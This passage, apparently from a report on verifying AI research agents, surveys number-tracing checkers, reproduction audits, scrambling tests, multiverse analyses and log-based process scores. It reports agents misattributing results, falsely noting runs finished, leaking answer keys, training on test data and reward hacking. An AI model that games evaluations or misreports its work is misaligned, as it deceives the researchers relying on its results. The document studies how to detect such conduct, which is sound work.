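Most agents' papers come without claim-by-claim records, so a checker has to work out which result each number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did this by hand for 256 numbers from 18 of the papers in *Into the Unknown*. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the other 211, the researchers traced 158 to the right result, found 47 in the agent's files only as something else, and found no source in the files for 6. The 47 misattributed numbers make up 89 percent of the 53 unsupported ones, or 81 percent after correcting for how the researchers drew the sample.

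One paper gave 0.045 as the error of a new method, but in the files this number was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another paper reported the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its proposed method. Some papers presented the result from a single seed as an average over several. The only match for a reported overhead factor of 1.57 was a line giving the duration of a step as 1.57 seconds.

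The last example is a reason to be cautious about the 81 percent. An agent's files hold so many numbers that an invented value will often match one by accident and be counted as misattributed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, about 87 percent still matched something in the files, so a sample of purely invented numbers might give a similar percentage. Cases with a closely related source, such as the baseline's fidelity, are better evidence that agents mix up real results.

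### Why a search is not enough

The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted 87 to 95 percent of the unsupported numbers in the study.

Finding a reported number in the files doesn't show which run produced it, because the match may be due to chance. Suppose the files contain 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A number reported to three decimals covers a range of 0.001, so it will match about five of them on average, and the chance of no match is below 1 percent. A search will also find any number the agent copied from the wrong run, since that number is in the files too.

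Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also looks at the words around the number, using fixed rules and no language model. First, it finds all values in the result files that round to the reported number. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number the agent typed there is not evidence that an experiment produced it. It also skips bulk data, such as long lists of raw values.

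Next, it scores how well each match fits the context. If C is the set of meaningful words near the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the matching entry's label and file name, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| · √|C|)

The top of the fraction counts the words they share, and the bottom penalizes long, general labels that overlap with everything. Suppose the hospital paper contains the sentence "On the test set, the random forest reached an accuracy of 0.740 for heart failure patients," which has nine meaningful words. Three entries in the files might match 0.740.

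| Words in the entry's label and file name | Words shared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| test, scores, random, forest, accuracy | 4 | 4 / (√10 · √9) = 0.42 |
| validation, scores, random, forest, accuracy | 3 | 3 / (√11 · √9) = 0.30 |
| config, forest, subsample | 1 | 1 / (√11 · √9) = 0.10 |

The checker keeps the highest score, which must be at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.738 and 0.742, and computes

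p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

The checker certifies the number only if p is at most 0.1, so the real value has to beat all ten decoys. Otherwise, a person has to check it. If the results file lists forty similar random forests, one of them may well have an accuracy of 0.742 and an equally good label. The checker would then not certify 0.740, even if it is correct.

If 0.740 were only the validation accuracy, the best score would be 0.30, and the checker could still certify it as a test result. The word "validation" lowers the score only a little, even though it shows that the number is wrong.

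### How well the checker works

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92 percent (95 percent confidence interval 84 to 97). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed its thresholds before labeling any numbers. The word score provided nearly all the protection against misattribution, raising precision from 77 to 92 percent on its own. The decoys guard against accidental matches and cut the share of deliberately wrong values that the checker certified from 18.9 to 1.3 percent.

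The drawback is that the checker certified only 23 percent of results, after correction for the sampling. Of the results it did not certify, 57 percent were traceable in the final test sample and 72 percent in an earlier sample. In a paper with 100 results, it would certify about 23, and between 44 and 55 of the other 77 would also be traceable. A journal that rejected every uncertified number would therefore reject more traceable numbers than untraceable ones.

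Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. The table compares the methods on 129 results that they had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Results accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of all traceable results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
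| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The checker and Claude were equally precise here, at 89 percent, and Claude accepted far more of the supported numbers. But across all 211 results, Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with 7 for the checker. A reviewer could trust the numbers that both accept and use Claude to sort the rest. When Claude labeled one of the remaining numbers traceable, it was right 80 percent of the time. The papers averaged 147 numbers each, so a person would still have many to check.

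Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 99 papers. It certified 76 percent of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17 percent for each of the other seven agents. In the labeled sample, the checker found about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents, so they attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are. However, they drew about 40 percent of that sample from certified numbers, which could hide a difference between agents in the share found.

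If 92 percent of Astra's certified numbers are correct, then by a rough calculation the checker found at least 0.92 × 76 ≈ 70 percent of Astra's traceable numbers, compared with just over a third for agents overall. This suggests that Astra's papers are easier for the checker to match, perhaps because of how Astra labels its results. The gap is too large to ignore, but the checker finished only four of Astra's papers, and the gap doesn't directly measure honesty or care.

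Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90 percent of the integrity items in *Into the Unknown*, yet the checker certified only 14 percent of its numbers. The judge had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so it may have checked the main results and missed problems in the rest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 14 of the uncertified numbers. Some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while the agent had apparently calculated others during writing and never saved them.

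### Following the data further back

Tracing a score to its run is not enough if the run's input data is faulty. Sun and colleagues built a review tool for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The tool groups evidence from code and logs by activity, links each item to its source, and makes Codex inspect the relevant evidence before reporting a result.

In one test, Codex had to choose the best version of a classifier. The baseline got 86 of 120 validation cases right. Another version, trained with 80 samples added to the original 200, got 90 right. Without the review, Codex chose this version and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. With the review, it traced the added samples to their source and found that 8 of the 80 were slightly altered copies of validation records. It disclosed the leakage and kept the baseline.

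Both scores were real and came from the runs that Codex named, so checking the numbers alone would have missed the leak. It was discovered only because Codex asked where the training samples came from. The case does not show how much the leak added to the score, since four extra correct answers out of 120 could easily be luck. Retraining without the eight copies would have been a fairer test than dropping all 80 samples.

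Sun and colleagues built the task around a known problem and ran it once with the tool and once without, so this test cannot show how often the tool would find such leaks. On separate software tasks, they measured how often three models using the same method raised an alarm when nothing needed the user's attention. The rate ranged from 12 to 84 percent, depending on the model and the type of task.

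### Who writes the record

A complete chain from a number to its run does not make the experiment valid. The hospital's 74 percent could have a checksum, a commit, a seed and a link from the table cell to the results file, and still include patients who died at home among the good outcomes.

The record can also be wrong if the agent writes it, because the agent may be mistaken about which run finished. It is safer for the software that runs the agent to record each run's start, end, inputs and outputs. The paper can then take its numbers directly from the results files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that this would remove most of the misattribution they found, since agents would no longer retype values. An agent could still link to the wrong file, but a reviewer could see from the link which file it had used.

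Someone could also change the record afterward. Yin and colleagues suggest protecting it with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a checksum of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If a laboratory has to hide private data, the record should still show that the hidden item existed, so that reviewers can tell private evidence from missing evidence. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed report any protection against tampering. A hash chain doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was written, so it would have preserved GLM-5.3's false note that its reference runs were complete.

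## What does repeating or varying the analysis show?

With a good record, a checker can trace a number back to the run that produced it, but that run may be faulty. To test it, the checker can rerun the code, rewrite it, scramble the data, change the analysis choices or collect new data. Checks that change more of the study can generally reveal more kinds of fault.

| Check | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
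|---|---|---|
| Run the same code on the same data | A script that fails or gives a different number | Leakage, because a leaking program gives the same score every time |
| Write new code from the description | A coding slip, such as the one that lost 184 eyes | A mistake in the description, such as counting dead patients as good outcomes |
| Scramble or disturb the data | A procedure that finds effects in noise | A column that staff filled in after the outcome |
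| Run many defensible specifications | A result that depends on one choice | A flaw that all the specifications share |
| Collect new data | A model that fits only one year | A leaking column that is also in the new data |

### Running the same code again

Re-execution is the weakest of these checks, but many papers fail it. In July 2026, SAI, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used AI agents to audit all 168 papers chosen for talks at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7 percent of submissions. The agents downloaded the code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with each paper's claims.

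程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, reports that 92 of the papers made at least five checkable claims. Of these, the agents reproduced more than 40 percent of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80 percent in only 8. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) also reports 34 and 8, but out of the 105 papers for which SAI completed a reproduction. With either total, fewer than one paper in ten had more than 80 percent of its claims reproduced. The median paper had 28 to 30 percent reproduced.

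Some of the code lacked files or instructions, or needed software libraries that no longer work. Some of it ran but gave different results from those in the paper. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. One paper emphasized that its method trains only 0.77 percent of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31 percent. Another paper included a table on the reliability of a judge model that appears nowhere in its code.

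A failed reproduction doesn't show that a claim is false. 机器之心 puts the median cost of fully reproducing one paper at about $8,900, so a cheaper attempt may leave claims untested. The agent doing the checking can also make mistakes. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes a public challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51 percent of the papers, and 266 papers reproduced fully. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Some of these conflicts may come from shortcuts, since the organizers asked participants to publish their simplifications along with their results (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026).

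Often there isn't enough code to run. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare 100 papers from another leading conference with their code. Of these papers, 87 had released code, but only 8 had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. The agent reported 609 discrepancies. Machine learning researchers reviewed 120 of them and judged 1.7 percent incorrect and another 8.3 percent trivial. These findings seem far more reliable than the alleged astrophysics errors, probably because each one cites a specific place in the code and about half come with a test that a person can run.

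Rerunning an analysis can reproduce its result exactly without revealing a data leak. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, agents had to predict whether a flight would leave at least 15 minutes late. The instructions described one column as the scheduled departure time, but it held the actual departure time, which nobody could know in advance. Rerunning some of the finished programs gave scores within about 0.0002 of the originals.

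### Agents that check each other

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much running the code adds. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from.

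When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they confirmed every claim they tested. That is encouraging after the misattributed numbers in *Into the Unknown*, but recomputing checks only the last step, from the file to the paper. One agent reported 91.7 percent accuracy, then found in its own code that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy was 64.6 percent and the result was no longer significant. Recomputing from the output files would presumably have reproduced the 91.7 percent.

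The agents also founded a journal, whose referees read only the text of each paper. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total. In a test, the referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation, so the objection was almost no evidence that a draft was still faulty.

Checking worked better when someone looked at the code. While reviews were interrupted, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

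A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The scripts overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees' comments were a useful list of things to test, although most did not change the conclusion.

Running code helped much less with interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68 percent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. At one point, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

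### Writing the analysis again

Rewriting the code independently can catch mistakes that rerunning it would repeat. In the eye study, a second programmer might have written "at least" where the agent wrote "more than", and the different counts would have revealed the mistake.

Agents can do such rewrites, but Hans and Bilionis (2026) note in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent track its progress or check whether its evidence supports the claims of the paper being replicated. Their workflow makes each claim a separate target and requires the agent to record evidence for it.

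When the two versions disagree, either could be wrong. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had agents try to reproduce the main estimates of 305 finance papers, usually by rebuilding the data from the original databases. A reproduction succeeded if the estimate had the published sign, was significant at the 10 percent level and was close to the published size. The agents succeeded for 42 percent of the papers. They succeeded for 15 of the 18 papers for which they had found the authors' data or code, and for 39 percent of the rest.

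The rebuilt data probably explain many of the failures, though authors who share their files may also do more careful work. Gao and Xiao could compare sample sizes for some of the failures, and in 87 percent of those, the sample size differed from the published one by more than 1 percent.

### Scrambling the data

A scrambled-label test shows what the procedure would report if the outcomes were unrelated to the rest of the data. Suppose the hospital's agent scored forty models on 1,000 test stays and reported the best, at 74 percent. The checker randomly reassigns the outcomes in the whole table and reruns the entire procedure, including the choice among the forty models.

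Half the stays have a "yes", so a sound procedure should now score 50 percent on average, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points. The agent's procedure picks the best of forty scores, so it will average about 50 + 2.16 × 1.6 ≈ 53.4 percent if the models' errors are independent. The extra 3.4 points come entirely from picking the best score, and they are as large as the model's lead over the nurses' checklist.

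The checker repeats this with 99 different scrambles. If none of them reaches 74 percent, the p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. The model has therefore found a real pattern in the table, but the test can't show whether doctors could use that pattern on the day of discharge.

How the checker scrambles the outcomes determines which leaks the test reveals. Suppose 30 percent of the test stays belong to patients who are also in the training set, and the model recognizes these patients. If the checker scrambles each stay separately, a patient's outcome in March no longer predicts the one in October, and the score falls to 50 percent. If the checker gives each patient one random outcome for all their stays, the model gets every patient it recognizes right and guesses the rest, so it scores 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 percent. Neither version would reveal the leak from post-discharge prescriptions.

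### Two checks on an agent's conclusion

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* applies scrambling to the agent's whole analysis, including its conclusion. The agent, built on GPT-5.2-Codex, receives a dataset and a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin get more red cards. It answers on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

The researchers vary the task in five ways that should not change the answer. They add irrelevant columns, replace the column names with generic ones, swap the names around, tell the agent the answer is probably yes, or tell it the answer is probably no. They run each variation 20 times on the real data, which gives 100 answers. They collect another 100 answers in the same way after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns.

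The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. The Overlap check compares the two sets of answers. If f is the distribution of answers on the real data and g the distribution on the shuffled data, the overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the two distributions have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

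Of 11 datasets from published research, five passed both checks and five failed both. The remaining one, on California schools, passed only the Yes check. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly more positive than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending, which passed both. But the overlap was 0.28 for the schools and 0.10 for the mortgages, so the agent was worse at telling real data from noise for the schools than for the mortgages.

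The Yes check measures how consistently the agent leans toward yes, not how strong the evidence is. The 100 answers for the school data had a standard deviation of 19.9, which gives their average a standard error of about 2 points, so the average of 55.8 is nearly three standard errors above 50. With 10,000 answers, an average of 50.4 would pass. Large datasets can also lead an agent to say yes to tiny effects. When the researchers used comparison data with a weak real effect instead of none, the soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed.

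At least one run gave a positive answer for each of the 11 datasets, including the six that failed a check. Someone who restarts the agent until it gives a positive answer could therefore get one for any of these datasets. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is does not help much. A supervising agent predicted how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer, but its predictions correlated with the actual share at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

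Failing both checks does not mean that the data contain no effect, since the true answer may be a clear no. A conclusion can pass both checks and still be invalid. For example, a model that predicts diabetes from insulin prescriptions would probably pass, because it relies on a strong, stable pattern that disappears when the columns are shuffled.

### Running hundreds of defensible analyses

A specification is one full set of analysis choices, and a multiverse analysis runs every defensible specification. This used to take too much work for most researchers. In November 2026, Gao and Xiao published two studies in which agents run multiverse analyses.

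In the finance study, Gao and Xiao used agents built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 324 papers. After reproducing a paper's main estimate, an agent lists every choice that could affect it, such as which firms to include or how to measure the outcome. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and it rejected 21 percent of them. It then picks the four to eight most important choices, combines their remaining options in every possible way, and fixes the significance test before anyone sees the results. The median paper had 192 specifications. A third agent writes the code that runs them, and a fourth checks the code.

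For the claims that predict the direction of an effect, an average of 25 percent of specifications supported the claim, meaning the estimate had the published sign and a p-value below 0.10. Another 43 percent had the published sign but were not significant, and 32 percent had the opposite sign. For 23 percent of the claims, no specification gave support.

If there were no real effects and the tests were valid, about 5 percent of specifications would support a claim by chance. The 25 percent is well above that, but all the specifications for a paper use much the same data, so a chance pattern in that data can produce many supportive results. A real effect can also lose significance when an analysis option adds noise. Gao and Xiao do not think a credible result has to hold in every specification.

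The agents may also have been too strict with the original authors' choices, but when Gao and Xiao put back the options that the second agent had left out, average support among the affected papers rose only from 23 to 26 percent. For claims the agents had reproduced, the original authors' specification supported the claim in 81 percent of cases. Support fell to 64 percent when one choice was changed and to 47 percent when three or more were changed. The drop could mean that authors pick favorable specifications, or that they know their data better than the agents do.

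Some of the low support may come from the agents' mistakes. The first round of code checks found 67 critical and 371 serious problems. The agents resolved all the critical ones, but 108 serious problems in 69 papers were still open at the end. For 77 papers, the agents also had to replace some of the original data with data from another source.

### A flaw that every specification shares

Data problems matter less in the smaller study, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), because all ten papers came with data and the agents reproduced every main result. In this study, a specification supported a claim if its estimate had the same sign as the published one and a p-value below 0.05. The table shows five of the ten papers.

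| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and significant | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | Significance depends on how the authors define the outcome |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The original test overstates how much independent data there is |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | The result comes from comparisons with groups already affected by the policy |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | Significance depends on the choice of test |
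| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | An effect appears before the event that should cause it |

In Paper C, whole areas received the treatment, but the paper calculated its uncertainty as if smaller units had received it independently. This is like counting 600 brain recordings from 30 people as 600 cases. Correcting this left the effect about as large as before, but raised the p-value for the paper's own specification from below 0.001 to 0.15.

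Paper J has the largest share of supporting specifications in the table, but 90 of those 91 specifications also show an effect before the event happened. The groups must therefore have differed for a reason other than the event. Counting the supporting specifications would not have revealed this flaw, because nearly all of them shared it.

The code checks also caught serious mistakes by the agents. One agent called an invalid shuffling procedure a randomization test, and another let the real effect influence a test that was supposed to contain no effect. Both mistakes would have produced plausible numbers. The assessments cost between $28 and $96 per paper, so an author could afford one before submitting.

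### What new data can miss

Testing on new data can show that a result came from a lucky sample or that a model suits only one year. In the flight study, for example, about two thirds of the improvement disappeared on flights from the following year. But the data for those flights also included actual departure times, so the leak was still there. Collecting more data in the same way does not correct a mistake about what a column means.

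New data may not expose broken rules either. In one part of *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ten of 312 runs broke the rules by training on data reserved for evaluation or by calculating features from the rows they had to predict. Seven of these ten runs had the seven highest scores on a million flights that no agent had seen. The best of them scored 0.829, compared with 0.770 for the best run that followed the rules. The researchers found the violations by tracing how each program used the data.

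### Is agreement between agents good evidence?

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that copies of an agent can reproduce the same systematic errors, so a checker who runs ten agents and trusts the answer that most of them give could still be wrong. The chat-window and coding-tool runs that all lost the same 184 eyes are an example.

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be wrong together on only 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03 percent of questions, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right. But suppose half of each agent's errors come from a flaw in the model they share. All five will then be wrong on about 10 percent of questions and right on about 50 percent, so one unanimous answer in six will be wrong, which is only slightly better than the one in five for a single agent.

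Gao and Xiao measured such habits by giving 150 agents the same stock market data and six hypotheses. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, while 58 percent of human teams in an earlier study had used a method that none of the agents tried. The instructions may have encouraged this by specifying an average change per year. Methods also differed by model. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one statistic, and all of those built on Claude Opus 4.6 used another.

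Agents can give similar answers because they prefer the same method. Trading volume rose by about 6 percent a year when the Claude agents measured it in dollars and fell by about 5 percent when they measured it in shares. Sixty of the 150 Claude agents used shares, compared with 34 of 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models. The Codex estimates were much closer together only because nearly all of those agents chose the same measure.

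Letting agents read each other's work can make this worse. Written reviews by other agents hardly changed the spread of the estimates. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many switched methods, often without an analytical reason. For trading volume, 87 percent of the agents measuring it in dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those measuring it in shares switched to dollars.

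Using a different company's model helps somewhat. Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the assessment of all ten papers without access to the first results. It reached the same overall verdict on six. For Paper H, it used a different significance test and found support in 38 percent of specifications instead of none. For another paper, it never proposed a control that the Claude agents had always included, and it found support in 46 percent of specifications instead of 10 percent. Gao and Xiao therefore recommend collecting options from several models.

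Models from different companies can still share mistakes, because they learn from many of the same textbooks and papers. When Gao and Xiao compared three models on four of the papers, the models agreed where textbooks have a settled answer and disagreed where several tests are defensible. Giving agents separate roles does not guarantee independence either. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) describes a protein design team that used one agent to review the work of others. The reviewer helped, but it sometimes missed errors because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

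## Can the research process itself be scored?

Most of the checks so far test for a particular fault, such as a leaking column or a misattributed number. A process score measures how well an agent worked, based on its execution log rather than its final result. With a reliable process score, a laboratory could compare agents on problems whose answers nobody knows and pick out badly run studies for a person to read. *SciVisAgentBench* (Ai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that visualize scientific data, but leaves process scores to future work because judgments of logs are hard to reproduce and keep stable.

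### A checklist for each task

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checklist for each of 405 tasks about natural disasters. The agent receives a question and a folder of about 34 files, such as weather records and satellite data, and has to find the relevant ones itself. In one task, it must decide whether a coarse temperature dataset can replace a local hourly record of a five-day heat wave. The task requires the agent to work out how long the apparent heat (how hot the air feels) lasted and to count the warm nights. The coarse dataset is unsuitable because it lacks the apparent temperature and the daily minimum.

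Each checklist has five to eight criteria, worth 20 points in total, covering steps such as choosing suitable data, calculating correctly and ruling out other explanations. The agent can do the steps in any order. A judge built on GPT-4.1 reads the log and awards the points.

The judge also sees the correct answer and the agent's final answer, and its instructions forbid full credit for a method that gave a wrong result. Three or four of the 20 points go directly to the conclusion. The process score therefore has little room to differ from the answer score. For each of the 25 systems, the two averages differ by at most 5.2 points. Claude Fable 5, which ranked first overall, got 84.0 for its answers and 86.0 for its process, and GPT-4o got 37.4 and 41.1. The individual criteria can still help a developer find where a run went wrong.

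Such checklists take a lot of work. Twenty-six reviewers spent more than 50 hours each on average, or over three hours per task. They could write the criteria only because they knew the answers. Cui and colleagues have not yet measured how well the judge agrees with experts.

Scoring research with a general checklist does not require a known answer. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) applies the same 29 items to 40 tasks from ten sciences. Four coding agents using the same language model scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, too close to rank them. The breakdown is more useful, showing that the agents got 35 or 36 of 45 points for evidence that others can check, but only about 2 of 15 for control tests and 1 or 2 of 15 for robustness.

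### Fixed rules applied to the log

Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, does the scoring without a judge. An ordinary program compares the log with a set of rules that say which files the agent has to open, which it must not see, and after what date information is off limits. Software drafts the rules from an observed run and a person corrects them. At the hospital, the rules could forbid the agent to open the test set before it has chosen a model, or to use prescriptions from after discharge. The same log always gets the same score, which is

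S = (a · A + b · P) · (1 − v)²

where A is the score for the answer, P is the score for the path to it, and a and b are weights that add up to 1. The last factor is a penalty, in which v is the share of the agent's tool calls, such as searches and file openings, that broke a rule about access or dates.

Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about a simulated company. One question asked whether a certain web page had been created. The agent said no, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Two language models that saw only the question and the reply rated it 0.90 and 0.85. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the path 0.273, for a weighted total of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191.

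A fluent reply can hide a missing search, but the comparison between rules and judges was unfair because the two judges had neither the log nor the correct answer, while the score of 0 comes from an answer key. In another example, the agent broke the access rules seven times, but its published total of 0.230 is 0.6 × 0.384, the score without any penalty.

The penalty also depends on the share of calls that break a rule, so an agent can reduce it by making more harmless calls. With 10 violations in 40 calls, the agent keeps 0.75² ≈ 56 percent of its score. If it adds 160 harmless calls, it keeps 0.95² ≈ 90 percent. In a data analysis, one look at the test labels can invalidate the result, however many harmless commands the agent runs.

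### Turning a log into a graph

Shi and colleagues designed Open-Endedness Bench to score research logs without needing a correct answer or a checklist for each task. It compares what the agent wrote with what the agent ran.

First, a program divides the log into steps and stores the task's evaluation rules in a separate file. A judge then reads five steps at a time and fills in short cards. Some cards describe actions, such as checking an expectation or changing earlier work after unfavorable evidence. Others record statements, such as a belief, a prediction or an assumption that the agent relies on without testing. Some questions involve more than one step, for example whether a check tests a particular prediction. The judge answers each of these three times, and the majority answer is used. Finally, a program links the cards into a graph. Every statement starts as untested and becomes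 supported or contradicted when a linked action returns a result.

Suppose the hospital's agent writes that the blood value is its most useful predictor, then retrains the model without it, and the accuracy stays at 74 percent. The graph links this check to the statement and marks the statement as contradicted. If the agent later writes that it had expected this result, the graph still contains the original statement and its position in the log.

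Each card must quote its step word for word from the log, and the program discards any card whose quote does not appear there. This stops the judge from inventing an experiment. It also stops the agent from claiming afterward that it predicted a surprising result, provided the agent cannot edit the log. The judge may still misunderstand the quoted words.

An agent earns credit only for actions it carried out. While the first of four reference runs was still going, GLM-5.3 noted that it had finished all four. That note would have counted as an unsupported statement. Without this rule, an agent could raise its score by describing careful work it never did.

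### The formulas and one scored run

Open-Endedness Bench gives four scores and never combines them. The evidence score measures whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen. The experiment score measures whether its experiments answer questions it has written down, and the revision score whether it repairs or explains ideas that turn out to be wrong. These three are averages of rates of the form

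score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

An opportunity is a situation that calls for a particular response. Each experiment, for instance, is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. A rate based on fewer than five opportunities does not count toward the average.

In one run, the agent made 59 checks, and 33 of them changed the status of something it had written. It launched 62 experiments and reached a lasting verdict on 30. Its experiment score is therefore

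(33/59 + 30/62) / 2 = (0.56 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.52

Evidence also contradicted three of the agent's ideas, and the agent dealt with all three. That would be a perfect revision score, but the run gets no revision score because three cases are too few.

The fourth score measures whether the agent avoided reward hacking, which means manipulating the evaluation. It is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of separate violations, such as training on test items or picking a random seed by its score. A run with no violations scores 1, one with a single violation scores 0.5, and one with three scores 0.25. Shi and colleagues count violations instead of taking their share of all actions, so the penalty for a single violation does not shrink as the run gets longer, as it can in GroundEval.

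Open-Endedness Bench compared this score with the verdicts of outside auditors on PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. The auditors found cheating in 11 of 90 runs. Open-Endedness Bench flagged 10 of these and missed one because the script that built the training data was not in the log. It also flagged at least 12 of the 79 runs that the auditors had cleared, or about 15 percent. Some of these may be real violations, because the auditors looked only for test items in the training data and the use of forbidden models.

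### What 119 runs showed

Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs: 91 from PostTrainBench, 20 from Chip-Bench (where agents improve hardware designs), and 8 from the nanoGPT speedrun. They could compare the agent's verdict with the logged result for 310 speedrun experiments and 150 Chip-Bench experiments. The table shows how often an experiment actually beat the best result so far in its run, and how often a later experiment built on it.

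| The agent's verdict | Real improvement, speedrun | Real improvement, Chip-Bench | Built on later, speedrun | Built on later, Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

On the speedrun, only 16 percent of the improvements the agent claimed were real, but the claims were still somewhat informative because almost none of the other experiments were improvements. On Chip-Bench, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it made no claim about.

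The speedrun agents mistook noise for progress, because running the same recipe twice often changes the result more than a new idea does. They then built 194 of their 324 follow-up experiments (60 percent) on improvements that were not real. The standard is strict, however, because an agent that correctly noticed an improvement over its previous attempt would count as wrong if an earlier attempt had done better still.

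Shi and colleagues also looked for habits that go with good results. The length of a run made no difference. Good results were most strongly linked to the number of ideas the agent first tested in the second half of the run. On 9 of 10 tasks, the best run had more of these late ideas than the worst. But the researchers picked this habit because it had the strongest link, so luck may explain part of it. When one model ran the same task twice, the better run had more late ideas in 11 of 16 pairs. A split at least that favorable would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time.

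### Silent models and small samples

On PostTrainBench, Claude Opus 5 had the highest evidence score of six models (0.78) and by far the lowest experiment score (0.08). GPT-5.5 scored 0.66 for evidence and 0.51 for experiments. The experiment score counts every experiment as an opportunity, even when the log omits the model's reasoning and so has no written question or verdict to link to the experiment. Claude Opus 5's 0.08 therefore does not mean that it ran bad experiments. The evidence score takes its opportunities from the agent's own statements, so omitted reasoning reduces the number of opportunities instead of counting against the model.

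Some scores are based on very little data. Claude Fable 5's revision score of 0.60, for example, comes from a single run. Scores also depend on the judge, as the next table shows. It gives the average change in a score, on a 0-to-1 scale, when one factor changes.

| What changes | Evidence score | Experiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but the same judge scores the log again | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| The judge | 0.16 | 0.08 |
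| The run, with the same agent and task | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| The agent's model | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Changing the judge moves the evidence score about as much as changing the model under test. This is a good reason not to rank agents by an evidence score from one judge, though the comparison of judges covers only about a dozen Chip-Bench logs, and the other rows use PostTrainBench. The experiment score separates models better. Scoring also takes many calls to the judge, with a median of 652 per run.

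### Does a process score add anything?

Anyone who runs an agent already knows what the run cost and whether the result passed the obvious checks. A process score is worth paying for only if it predicts something that those two facts do not. Shi and colleagues looked for links between counts of actions and outcomes, but did not test whether their four scores predict the quality of the work.

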